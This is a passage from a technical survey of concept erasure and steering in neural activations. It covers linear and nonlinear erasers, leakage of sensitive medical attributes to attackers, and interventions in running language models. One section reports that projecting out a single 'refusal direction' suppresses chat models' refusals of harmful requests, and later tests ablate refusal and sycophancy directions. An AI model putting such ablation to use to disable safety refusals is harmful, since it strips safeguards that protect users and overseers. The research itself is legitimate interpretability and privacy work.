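| Fine: cosine similarity | 1 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Fine: word prediction (%) | 94.1 | 14.6 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Fine: word prediction, random directions (%) | | 4.9 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| Coarse: probe accuracy (%), majority 31.8 | 92.4 | 33.9 | 24.1 | 25.9 |
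| Coarse: directions removed | 0 | 240 | 12 | 12 |
| Coarse: cosine similarity | 1 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Coarse: word prediction (%) | 94.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 90.2 |
| Coarse: word prediction, random directions (%) | | 90.2 | 94.1 | 94.0 |

All three methods brought the probe's accuracy close to or below that of always guessing the most common tag, but they give very different impressions of how much BERT depends on parts of speech. In the original experiment, removing coarse tags with INLP cut word prediction accuracy to 61.9 percent, while with LEACE it stayed at 90.2 percent. Most of the original drop therefore probably came from other information that INLP deleted along with the tags. It's also possible that BERT's prediction layer uses nonlinear traces of the tags that LEACE leaves and INLP destroys.

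Removing random directions is a control for general damage. For fine-grained tags, INLP did less harm than this control, so Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that the INLP result can't establish that BERT uses these tags. But the control was hardly informative, because BERT's activations have 768 dimensions and removing 765 random directions leaves only three. For grammatical relations, INLP used 779 directions, and that many random directions span the entire space. INLP's own 779 directions overlap more and lowered the rank by only 629.

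For mean projection and LEACE, the control has the opposite problem. It deletes the same number of directions but changes the activations less. For grammatical relations, the cosine similarity between the original and edited activations was 0.97 after removing 41 random directions, compared with 0.83 for mean projection and 0.92 for LEACE. Some of the extra harm from the targeted edits could therefore come from their size alone. A control matched for size would show whether it does.

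In the second control, the researchers added the correct tags back to the edited activations and measured how well a linear layer could predict the words. After mean projection or LEACE, accuracy rose to almost 97 percent for all three properties. After INLP, it reached 87.1 percent for grammatical relations, 92.2 percent for fine-grained tags and 96.6 percent for coarse ones. INLP had therefore removed information about the words that the tags could not replace. Scores above the original 94.1 percent suggest that the test measures what a newly fitted layer can extract, rather than whether BERT's original behaviour returns.

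The rank measurements need some caution because mean projection of the coarse tags appeared to raise the rank of the test activations by 17. Multiplying data by a matrix can never raise their rank, so the increase must come from rounding or from the threshold for counting a dimension, although the researchers suggest that the edit removed noise. The main results also come from a single run of each experiment. The pattern was the same when BERT predicted hidden words. Removing coarse tags lowered accuracy from 57.0 percent to 50.4 with LEACE, 48.6 with mean projection and 33.3 with INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first, because it needs less computation, and adding LEACE if the controls reveal problems.

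### Source and language in document embeddings

Erasure can also make stored vectors more useful. An embedding model turns a document into one vector, so people can find documents on the same subject by looking for vectors that are close together. But the vectors also reflect a text's source and language. If someone pools senators' tweets with summaries of bills, a clustering algorithm may separate the tweets from the summaries instead of grouping the texts by topic.

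In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to remove information about source or language from the vectors of ten embedding models. They describe each document's vector as a sum of parts due to its content, its source and other influences. The similarity of two documents is the dot product of their vectors, so it includes source-source and source-content terms as well as the content-content term that people want. LEACE deletes the source terms, but it may also distort the content term if some topics are more common in one source than in another.

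The largest gains came from summaries of Swiss court decisions in several languages. The task was to find the summary of the same case in another language among many unpaired summaries. For German and Italian, the model E5-large ranked the right document first 17.5 percent of the time before the edit and 82.6 percent after it. Clustering by topic also improved. For bills mixed with newspaper articles, cluster purity (the share of documents that belong to their cluster's main topic) rose from 0.380 to 0.549 with GIST-small.

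Fan and colleagues fitted LEACE on one collection and applied it to unrelated retrieval and similarity benchmarks, where the scores stayed about the same. Deleting principal components, which doesn't use the labels, gave less consistent gains and clearly lowered the benchmark scores. LEACE helped more when the first principal component accounted for a larger share of the variance (a correlation of 0.79), probably because that component often captured the language or source.

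LEACE did not help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of texts. An average over a few articles is a poor estimate, and with so many outlets LEACE also has to delete many directions. Fan and colleagues mention earlier work by others in which removing language with LEACE gave mixed results for retrieval. They suggest that matching a short query to a document may benefit less than matching two documents.

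These experiments measured similarity directly and did not train new probes, so the method of reading the representations was fixed. They were also well suited to testing label-dependent subtraction, because anyone who pools such a collection knows each document's language and could subtract that language's average vector. This is a smaller edit than LEACE, but the main experiments do not include it.

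## What nonlinear and better-informed adversaries recover

Suppose that after erasure two equally large classes are both normally distributed along a coordinate x with mean 0, but the variance is 1 in class A and 4 in class B. Because the means are equal, logistic regression gives x a weight of zero and does no better than chance. But values far from zero come mostly from class B, so a classifier that assigns points to B whenever |x| is above 1.36 classifies 66 percent of them correctly. If ten independent coordinates all differ in this way, a threshold on the sum of their squares classifies 93 percent correctly.

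LEACE and mean projection are designed to equalise the class means, and they generally leave other differences between the classes in place. Fixed subtraction is invertible, so it does not stop any attacker retrained on the modified activations.

### What equal means leave behind

Even after an eraser equalises the means and covariances of two classes, their distributions can still differ in shape. Suppose class A lies on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and class B is normally distributed with variance 0.5 in each of two coordinates. Both classes have mean zero and the same covariance matrix. An attacker can still tell them apart by measuring distance from the origin, since every point of class A is at distance exactly 1 and practically no point of class B is.

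A classifier with linear scores can also recover a guarded concept if it has more than two outputs. In the first example, suppose a classifier has the outputs "left", "middle" and "right", with scores −x, 1.36 and x. It picks the output with the highest score, so it answers "middle" when |x| is below 1.36. Reading "middle" as class A and the other two answers as class B reproduces the threshold on |x| and is right 66 percent of the time. In 2023 Shauli Ravfogel, Yoav Goldberg and Ryan Cotterell studied this problem as *log-linear guardedness*. A log-linear model turns linear scores into class probabilities, as logistic regression does. They showed that, under certain assumptions, a two-class log-linear model cannot recover an erased two-class concept, but a model with more classes sometimes can. A profession classifier trained on guarded data may therefore reveal gender through the pattern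 of predicted professions.

Finally, the attacker may know something that the activation doesn't contain. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives an extreme example in which a diagnosis and a sensitive attribute are each decided by a fair coin flip, and the activation is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. Even with unlimited data, an attacker who sees only the activation can predict the attribute no better than chance, but one who also knows the diagnosis can work it out every time.

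### An attacker who knows the diagnosis

Hospitals increasingly share the activations an image model computes from their X-rays instead of the X-rays themselves. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* examines what an outsider can learn from these activations. A hospital has images labelled with a diagnosis and a sensitive attribute, and recipients are allowed to predict only the diagnosis. The hospital fits an eraser on its own data and releases the erased activations. The attacker knows the attribute for some of the released images, trains a classifier on those, and applies it to the rest. The attacker could be a participating clinic that looks up its own patients' records, and needs neither the eraser nor the original activations.

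The main experiment uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The diagnosis is a collapsed lung, and the attribute is the presence of a chest tube. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so a tube reveals past treatment and the two labels are closely associated. Of the images with a tube, 88 percent show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without one.

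The diagnosis alone therefore reveals a lot about the tube. Someone who guesses "tube" for every collapsed lung reaches an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.88 − 0.11)/2, or 0.886, without looking at any activation. The paper treats this as permitted, because recipients are supposed to learn the diagnosis. It calls anything more that the activations reveal about the tube *conditional leakage*. To measure it, the researchers tell the attacker the true diagnosis and score how well the attacker separates images with a tube from those without one, among images with the same diagnosis.

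Ordinary linear guardedness equalises the class means over the whole dataset, while conditional guardedness would equalise them within each diagnosis. The paper proves that no release can satisfy both if the two labels are associated and the activations still carry a linear signal about the diagnosis.

To see why, suppose a linear score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for other images, and meets the conditional requirement, so that a tube makes no difference to the average within either diagnosis. Images with a tube then average 0.88, because 88 percent of them show a collapsed lung, and images without one average 0.11. Ordinary guardedness requires these averages to be equal. That is only possible if the two labels are unassociated or if the score has the same average for both diagnoses, which makes it useless for telling them apart. The same argument, applied to whole distributions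 instead of averages, also rules out a perfect nonlinear eraser. If the erased activations are independent of the tube but still contain information about the lung, someone who knows the diagnosis can recover information about the tube from them.

LEACE isn't safe against this attacker even when the labels are unassociated. With a two-class attribute, it removes at most one dimension. If the presence of a tube shifts the activations in one direction for collapsed lungs and in another for healthy ones, part of at least one shift survives.

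### Erasing within each diagnosis

The paper's remedy, *task-conditional LEACE* (TC-LEACE), is designed for conditional rather than ordinary guardedness. It applies the LEACE formula to two labels together. For images with a collapsed lung, the first label is the tube indicator minus its average in that group. For all other images, it is zero. The second label is defined the same way for images without a collapsed lung. The edit removes up to two dimensions. The hospital needs the tube and collapsed-lung labels to fit the edit, but then applies the same affine map to every image without using its labels.

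The table gives AUROCs for activations from RAD-DINO, the model trained on chest X-rays. For the first two rows, the researchers trained both a logistic regression and a small neural network, and used whichever did better on validation data. All scores come from new patients.

| Reader | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attacker with the diagnosis, scored within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
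| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Linear classifier for collapsed lungs | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Neural network for collapsed lungs | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

An attacker who has the diagnosis scores 0.771 on the LEACE version, far above chance. A hospital could easily conclude that this version is safe, because the attacker without the diagnosis scores 0.804, less than the 0.886 that anyone gets from the diagnosis alone. The first row would also lead the hospital to choose the wrong eraser. TC-LEACE looks worse there only because it keeps the permitted association between the tube and the lung. Within each diagnosis, the two erasers leak about equally.

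LEACE also damages the linear classifier for collapsed lungs much more, mainly for treated patients (those with a tube). Before the edit, this classifier separated collapsed lungs with a tube from images with neither a tube nor a collapsed lung with an AUROC of 0.949. LEACE lowered that to 0.614. For collapsed lungs without a tube, the AUROC fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. LEACE lowers the scores of treated patients because it makes images with and without a tube score the same on average. The neural network's performance hardly drops, so most of the diagnostic information remains in nonlinear form.

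As seen earlier, fitting TC-LEACE on the released activations nearly eliminates its linear leak. Fitting LEACE the same way is not enough, as the proof predicts. Logistic regression given the diagnosis still scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses, although LEACE had equalised the overall means on these same images. A neural network still reached 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE.

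The same hospital data provide a test of label-dependent subtraction. Post-hoc orthogonalization, an earlier method for medical images, makes the same edit as oracle LEACE, up to a constant. After this edit, a neural network given the diagnosis detected tubes better. Its score rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text.

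One reason is that the edit creates a gap between images with and without a tube that have the same diagnosis. The linear score from the proof averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the others, so the method moves the two groups 0.77 closer together. Within each diagnosis there was no gap before the edit, so collapsed lungs with a tube now score 0.77 lower than collapsed lungs without one. An attacker who knows the diagnosis can use this difference. The edit can also leave traces of the label in the activations, as in the earlier lookup-table example of oracle LEACE.

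The paper repeats the attack on its 85 pairs of CelebA face attributes. One attribute in each pair is the permitted task and the other is the secret, for example "smiling" and "high cheekbones". After LEACE, linear attackers barely beat chance on these pairs, but a neural network without the task label averaged 0.863 to 0.903, depending on the model. With the label, the attackers averaged 0.860 to 0.900 within each task group, and LEACE had removed only 3 to 9 percent of their original advantage over chance. The nonlinear attack is the main threat here, and knowing the task label matters little because the attributes in most pairs are only weakly associated.

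TC-LEACE barely helped against these attackers, lowering the average score by less than 0.01. Linear task classifiers lost less accuracy with it when the two attributes were strongly associated, but the difference over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### How nonlinear erasers work

To stop a nonlinear attacker, an eraser has to make the whole distribution of activations the same in every class, so it needs a measure of how different two distributions are. A common choice is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It uses a similarity between two points, such as exp(−(x − y)²/2), which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity of two random points from class A, plus the same average for class B, minus twice the average similarity between a point from A and a point from B. With this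 kind of similarity, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In the first example the average similarity is 0.577 within class A, 0.333 within class B and 0.408 between them. The result is 0.577 + 0.333 − 2 × 0.408, or about 0.094, so the measure detects the difference in variance. If we used the dot product as the similarity, the formula would give the squared length of the mean difference, which is zero here.

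LEOPARD, the method presented in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, searches for an orthogonal projection that minimizes this measure. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Gradient descent adjusts a matrix, with a penalty that keeps it close to an orthogonal projection, and a final step replaces it with the nearest exact projection. The search is poor at removing strong linear signals, so a "cascaded" version first removes the differences between the class means with an orthogonal variant of LEACE.

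However, a projection can only delete whole dimensions, and a concept may affect the shape of the data along many of them. On 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors, keeping only 125 dimensions reduced a nonlinear gender classifier's accuracy from 100 percent to 51.8 percent, where chance is 50. The correlation with human judgments of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.64. But on tweets labelled by dialect, as a stand-in for race, the classifier was still 57.2 percent accurate when only 15 dimensions remained. Two earlier methods that edit the data with neural networks, FaRM and KRaM, lowered accuracy on the tweets to 53.7 percent and preserved sentiment better.

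*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces Obliviator, a method that edits activations with a neural network. It measures dependence with the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the activations and smooth functions of the label. For a two-class concept, this is equivalent to comparing the classes with MMD. Obliviator alternates between two steps. First it trains the network so that its output depends less on the concept but still depends strongly on the original activations. Then it looks for functions of that output that are uncorrelated with the concept but strongly related to the information worth keeping, and uses them as the input to the next round. Both steps can also use task labels, such as professions, if they are available.

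This goes further than earlier kernel methods, which pass the activations through a fixed set of nonlinear functions and then erase the concept linearly from the result. Those methods protect only against attackers who apply a linear classifier to the outputs of the same functions. For instance, if an eraser equalises the average of x² between two classes, an attacker who uses x⁴ can still distinguish them in some cases.

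Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, argue that Obliviator preserves the wrong quantity, because a high HSIC with the original activations doesn't guarantee that much information about them remains. They train an encoder that turns an activation into an erased version, and a decoder that reconstructs the original from the erased version and the concept label. An HSIC penalty pushes the erased version towards independence from the concept. Since the decoder is given the label, the erased version only needs to contain the information that the label doesn't provide.

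Simai and colleagues prove that, if the reconstruction is perfect and the independence exact, no other deterministic edit that completely hides the concept retains more information. The proof assumes each activation comes from the concept and a remainder independent of it. Biographies don't fit this assumption well, because gender and profession are associated in them. In a simulation, small departures from the assumption caused only small losses.

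The table compares the methods on BERT activations from the biographies, using new nonlinear classifiers to predict gender. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 53.5 percent of the time.

| Edit | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
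| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56 | about 56 | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 | Simai and colleagues |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56 | about 74 | Simai and colleagues |

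The two papers used different classifiers, so small differences between their rows mean little. But LEACE lowered profession accuracy by only about two points on similar data, while all the nonlinear erasers except the newest lowered it by between 14 and 29. The loss also depends on the model that produced the activations. With activations from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator could erase gender with only a mild loss of profession accuracy when given the profession labels. They conclude that the trade-off partly reflects how a particular model entangles gender and profession, rather than how the two are related in the world.

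### Small steps that stay near the data

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, keep the original coordinates and move each activation separately. Their hypothesis is that natural activations lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension than the whole space, and that an edit does less harm to other concepts if it moves along this surface. MANCE works in rounds:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept, and compute for each activation the direction in which the network's output changes fastest.
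2. Find the activation's nearest neighbours among the unedited activations, and use PCA to find the directions in which these neighbours vary most.
3. Keep only the part of the network's direction that lies along those neighbour directions, giving more weight to the ones with more variation. Call the result u, scaled to length one.
4. Replace x by x − λ(u·x)u, where λ is as large as possible without moving x further than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

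The method trains a new network only every eighth round, to save time.

With λ = 1, the last step would be an orthogonal projection that removes each activation's component along its own direction u. The average λ in the text experiments was about 29, so a step can move an activation far past the point where that component is zero. In this respect, MANCE is more like subtracting a chosen amount. The best version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes two directions along which the class covariances differ most.

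Avitan and colleagues tested the methods on activations from 13 language models, with gender, sycophancy and the safety of a response as the concepts to remove. They allowed each method to lower accuracy on a control concept, such as profession for gender, by at most a fixed number of points. They then measured how far a new neural network's accuracy at predicting the removed concept exceeded that of always guessing the most common class. With a limit of three points, the average excess was 18.6 points after LEACE, 13.8 after INLP, 4.0 after Obliviator and 0.0 after MANCE++. MANCE++ stayed within the limit in 37 of the 39 combinations of model and concept. Gender was the hardest concept to remove. With a limit of five points, MANCE++ reduced the network's accuracy to chance for 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so for none.

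The zero makes the result look slightly better than it is. A method like MANCE produces a long series of edited versions, and the researchers report whichever version within the limit scores closest to chance on the test set. With 2,400 test examples, an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about one point, so a long series will often contain a version that happens to score almost exactly at chance. The comparison with Obliviator is also unclear, because one table shows it staying within the three-point limit in 13 combinations and another in all 39.

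As evidence for the hypothesis about the surface, Avitan and colleagues ran a version of MANCE++ without step 3. It left an excess of 9.8 points at the three-point limit and met that limit in only 30 combinations. But this version also removed the cap on distance and used the same λ for every activation. The cap could account for some or all of the improvement, since with λ fixed at 29, an activation with a large component along u moves very far.

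LEACE takes seconds and MANCE about eight minutes on one fast GPU. Obliviator's output can have a different number of coordinates from the original activation, in which case it can't go back into the network.

d_model, a company that trains language-model agents to do research on model internals, has also asked such agents to invent erasure algorithms. It reports that the agents beat LEACE against nonlinear classifiers without disturbing the activations more, but its announcement gives no figures. LEACE is a low bar for this purpose.

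### The limits of perfect erasure

An eraser that hides a concept from every attacker must also destroy some information about anything associated with that concept. Suppose half the X-rays showed a tube, and the rates of collapsed lungs were still 88 percent with a tube and 11 percent without. Any diagnosis computed from perfectly erased activations must be positive equally often in both groups. If it is positive for a share q of each group, it is wrong for at least 0.88 − q of the images with a tube and q − 0.11 of the others. The average error is therefore at least 0.77/2, or 38 percent. In the Dunedin data only 7 percent of the images show a tube, so the same calculation gives a minimum of about 6 percent.

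*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information can survive in total, whatever the task. It measures information in bits. If X is the original activation, Z the erased one and A the concept, perfect erasure means that Z is independent of A. The limit is then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A),

where I(Z; X) is the number of bits that Z carries about X, and H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows the concept. The reasoning is short. The eraser sees only X, so telling someone A in addition to X doesn't help them predict Z. The information that Z carries about X is therefore the same as the information it carries about X and A together, and this splits into what Z says about A, which is zero, and what it says about X once A is known. The second part can't exceed H(X | A).

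For example, suppose there are four equally likely activations, one each for a male nurse, a male surgeon, a female nurse and a female surgeon. Together, gender and profession make up two bits of information, so an edit that removes all gender information can leave at most one bit. Mapping both nurses to one point and both surgeons to another leaves exactly one bit.

The paper assumes that the set of possible activations is finite and that classes never share an activation, so each activation determines its concept. It says that an edit can reach the limit if the classes have the same probabilities up to relabelling, as in the example, but not otherwise. This is right for deterministic edits. If men were nurses or surgeons with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and women with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, no fixed mapping could give both genders the same distribution and still keep the professions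 distinct.

A random edit can do better. One such edit has three output points with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It sends male nurses to the first point and male surgeons to the second or third. It sends female nurses to the first or second and female surgeons to the third. With suitable probabilities for the random choices, both genders have the same distribution over the points. Someone who knows the gender can still tell the profession from the point, so the edit retains H(X | A), which is 0.86 bits, and reaches the limit even though the classes are unequal.

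But reaching the limit may be of little use. The random edit reveals the profession fully only to a person who already knows the gender. In the first version of the example, we could also map male nurses and female surgeons to one point, and male surgeons and female nurses to the other. That edit also retains one bit, but nobody can learn anything about the profession from the result alone. Measured against the limit, it is as good as an edit that keeps the profession, which is the one an employer needs to predict professions.

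The paper also derives a practical method that estimates the distribution of activations in each class and maps these distributions to a common one. The method reached the limit on synthetic three-dimensional data with equal classes. On real embeddings of up to 3,072 dimensions, it hid the concept better than the earlier methods it was compared with, but perfect erasure is no longer guaranteed because the distributions there are only estimates.

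### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack rules out only the classifiers that someone tried. Suppose two classes have the same means, but each of 768 independent coordinates has variance 1 in one class and 1.1 in the other. The best classifier that uses a single coordinate is right 51 percent of the time, while one that sums the squares of all 768 coordinates and applies a threshold is right about 82 percent. A general-purpose neural network trained on a few thousand examples might miss this pattern, but an attacker who thought to try the sum of squares would find it immediately.

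The choice of attacker also affected the scores in the hospital experiment. The researchers used validation data to choose between logistic regression and the neural network, but each validation set contained at most nine images with a tube and no collapsed lung, so they sometimes chose the weaker attacker. With activations from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, the selected attacker scored 0.671 after LEACE, while the neural network alone scored 0.723. With BiomedCLIP, the scores were 0.648 and 0.731.

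Akbari and colleagues guard against this by training several nonlinear classifiers and reporting the highest accuracy. On the biographies, the best classifier still predicted gender at least 8 points above chance after every earlier method they tested, including KRaM. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, which used a single type of network as the classifier, accuracy after KRaM was only 3 points above chance. The two papers trained KRaM separately, so the stronger attack may not explain the whole difference.

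Accuracy also doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* therefore also reports the *minimum description length*, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using a classifier trained on the activations. It is small if the classifier learns the concept from a few examples. On the biographies, LEOPARD with 150 dimensions left a lower gender accuracy than FaRM (55.9 versus 58.8 percent), but FaRM had the longer description (237 versus 192 kilobits). An attacker with few labelled examples might therefore do worse against FaRM than against LEOPARD, even though one with many does better.

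To judge whether a score near chance indicates a leak, one can run the same attack on labels that contain no information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis in the attacker's training data and repeated the attack 20 times. The resulting AUROCs ranged up to about 0.58, so a score of 0.55 in the hospital data would be compatible with either no leak or a modest one. On CelebA, which has far more images, the corresponding threshold was 0.523, so the same attack could detect a much smaller leak.

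## Interventions in running language models

A language model writes text one token at a time. For each token, every layer adds its output to a running sum, the *residual stream*, which later layers take as input. Researchers can edit this sum at chosen layers while the model writes, then count how often the text shows some behaviour, such as answering in Chinese. The weights stay frozen, so later layers can't adapt to the edit as they could during training. A subtraction can therefore change the model's behaviour completely even though it removes no information.

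### Sufficiency and necessity

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) give the usual interpretation that adding a direction tests whether it is *sufficient* to produce a behaviour, while projecting it out gives evidence about whether it is *necessary*. Subtracting the direction likewise tests whether pushing activations away from it is enough to reduce the behaviour.

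Projecting out a direction and subtracting along it can give different results. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes a model that stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y), where y is 2 for yes and 0 for no. A later layer produces the behaviour when the two coordinates add up to more than 1. Projecting out the first coordinate turns (2, 2) into (0, 2), and the behaviour continues. Subtracting 4 from the first coordinate gives (−2, 2), and the behaviour stops. Subtraction along the first coordinate can therefore stop the behaviour even though the model doesn't need that coordinate to produce it. A new classifier could still read y after either edit.

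Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran both tests on the language in which a model answers. At each layer, Srivastav ran PCA on the activations of translated sentence pairs and kept the component that best separated the two languages. In a two-billion-parameter Qwen model, Chinese characters made up 89.0 percent of the output before the edit. Shifting the activations at layer 18 towards English by twice the average distance between the languages cut this to 0.3 percent. Shifting them by five times that distance cut it to 0.1 percent, while a shift of the same size in a random direction left it at 86.6 percent.

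Projection around the mean hardly changed the output at early and middle layers. The share of Chinese fell substantially only at layer 24, the last one, where it was 17.6 percent. Srivastav does not conclude that the direction is strictly necessary.

The two edits also differ in size. The mean of a dataset with equal amounts of Chinese and English lies midway between the languages, so projecting around it moves a typical Chinese activation half the distance to English. The push at layer 18 moved it twice the full distance, four times as far as projection would. Projection may have failed at the middle layers because it moved the activations too little.

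The difference between the two edits nearly disappeared in one experiment that matched their scales. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts with conflicting instructions. The best additive edit scored 0.530 and the matched projection-based edit scored 0.522. The choice of direction mattered far more. The direction that best separated the classes scored only 0.156 when added, and it caused refusals and repetition. Researchers also need to check that the text is still coherent, because one setting had a raw score of 0.276 even though 98.3 percent of its outputs were repetition loops.

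A direction can also fail to control a model's behavior both when it is added and when it is projected out. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), probes detected empathy in the activations of three models. Adding a direction taken from the models' own responses changed a judge's empathy scores by at most 0.20. Projecting out the empathy directions at every layer and token mostly had no more effect than projecting out random directions, with one exception in a Gemma model.

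### The refusal direction

The best-known example of a direction that passed both tests is the one for refusal. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that adding a single direction made chat models refuse harmless requests, and that projecting it out suppressed their refusals of harmful ones. The result made directional ablation a standard tool. It also showed that anyone with access to a model's activations can interfere with a safeguard that depends on so few dimensions.

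Wang and colleagues repeated the tests on two models and confirmed the result for refusals that come from safety training. They also found that several different directions gave comparable control, so more than one direction may pass both tests. When the models refused ordinary requests because they had been instructed to decline everything, even five-dimensional subspaces did not reliably control the refusals. The same behaviour can therefore depend on different directions in different contexts.

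### Choosing the value that projection leaves behind

Marshall and colleagues objected to treating the origin as the absence of a concept, and they derive a better reference point from the class means. Let m₁ be the average activation with the behaviour and m₀ the average without it. Let δ = m₁ − m₀, and let d be δ scaled to length one. They want an edit with an adjustable setting α, so that the edited activations average m₀ at α = 0 and m₁ at α = 1.

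Such an edit can delete the component along d and put back a fixed amount k:

x′ = x − (d·x)d + kd.

The two class means differ only along δ, so their remaining parts already agree, and only k needs choosing. It must equal d·m₀ at α = 0 and d·m₁ at α = 1. These two values differ by the length of δ, which gives

x′ = x − (d·x)d + (d·m₀)d + αδ.

This is *affine concept editing* (ACE). Dropping the last two terms gives plain projection, and keeping only x and αδ gives fixed addition. Suppose the component along d averages 9 when the behaviour is present and 7 when it is absent.

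| Edit | 9 becomes | 7 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract δ | 7 | 5 |
| Plain projection | 0 | 0 |
| ACE, α = 0 | 7 | 7 |
| ACE, α = 1 | 9 | 9 |

Subtraction brings the first group to the right value but moves the second group too far. Plain projection sets both groups to 0, which is 7 below the average without the behaviour, a distance 3.5 times the gap between the groups. The later layers may never have received such a value in training.

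Marshall and colleagues tested ACE on refusal in ten models, using another language model as the judge. Under fixed addition, the result depended heavily on the prompt. ACE reduced this dependence, though not completely. Settings slightly outside the 0 to 1 range worked best, and in some models no method gave full control.

Plain projection failed most clearly in a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent network that carries a fixed-size state from token to token instead of looking back at all earlier tokens. Plain projection made the model write nonsense, while ACE left its text coherent. The researchers inspected the activations and found that plain projection was too strong an edit in this model, unlike in Llama 2.

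Marshall and colleagues also tried LEACE in preliminary experiments. It did not make the behaviour depend less on the prompt, and it was "actively detrimental in many cases". One possible reason is that, unless the data are whitened, LEACE generally lets the component along δ vary from input to input, as when it turned (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂) in the earlier example. A later layer that uses this component would still respond differently to different prompts, whereas ACE makes the component constant. They did not test this explanation.

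### Detecting, subtracting and projecting with the same direction

In April 2026 an independent researcher compared using a direction to detect a behaviour, to reduce it by subtraction, and to suppress it by projection. The tests covered refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families. The directions came from mean differences and from logistic regression.

Subtracting more of any direction made the behaviour less frequent, but projection often failed. The author also reports that every direction detected the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, although the results list 0.49 for the mean difference in Mistral.

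| Model and behaviour | Cosine after "whitening" | Projecting out the mean difference | Projecting out the logistic-regression direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | at least 0.92 | suppresses it | suppresses it |
| Gemma-2, refusal | 0.54 | raises it by 3 points | suppresses it |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | 1.00 | suppresses it | no effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 0.12 | fails | fails at three of four checkpoints |

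The author's explanation is that a mean difference can consist largely of a confound, such as formality or sentence length, that varies strongly within each class. To check this, the author found the direction of greatest variance within the classes, projected it out of the data and recomputed the mean difference. The author calls this whitening, although it removes one direction instead of rescaling them all. The table gives the cosine between the mean differences before and after this step.

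If the step only deletes one direction, the squared cosine is the share of the mean difference's squared length that remains. That share is 1.4 percent for Mistral, 29 percent for Gemma, and 100 percent for sycophancy in Llama-3. In Gemma, projecting out the new mean difference lowered the refusal rate by 17 points, whereas projecting out the old one had raised it by 3. In Llama-3, the same correction made projection slightly less effective against refusal. Deleting the direction of greatest variance is not always an improvement, because that direction may carry part of the behaviour itself.

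A confounded direction can still steer well. Suppose its cosine with the direction the model uses is 0.12. A push of length a along the confounded direction moves the activation by 0.12a along the direction the model uses, and a larger a can make up for the small cosine. Projecting out the confounded direction involves no length to adjust, and it leaves 1 − 0.12², or 98.6 percent, of a component along the direction the model uses.

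The author turned these results into a procedure that uses the plain mean difference if the cosine is at least 0.80 and the corrected one otherwise. It then projects out the chosen direction and accepts it only if the confidence interval for the change in behaviour excludes zero. The procedure found a working direction in 17 of 22 combinations and reported none in the other five. But the threshold comes from a gap between 0.55 and 0.92 in these same results, and the author is least confident that it transfers to other behaviours. The count of 17 is also not an independent check, because the procedure's last step is the projection test. The author adds that the study covers only two behaviours and linear directions, and that later layers could restore what projection removes.

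### Why deleting a probe's direction can miss the concept

Jiang tested projection on small models trained to track a known quantity, such as the parity of a string (whether it has contained an odd number of ones so far). After deleting the direction of a linear probe, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original probe's. The quantity could still be decoded from the activations, so the size of any drop in the model's performance could not show whether the model needed it.

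Jiang then removed whole subspaces with INLP, which projects out one probe direction after another. For parity and a task about combining permutations, deleting one direction had reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 percent. Deleting the INLP subspace reduced it by 78 to 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9 percent. In the pretrained models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which Jiang fine-tuned on parity, deleting the INLP subspace reduced it by 71 and 89 percent, respectively.

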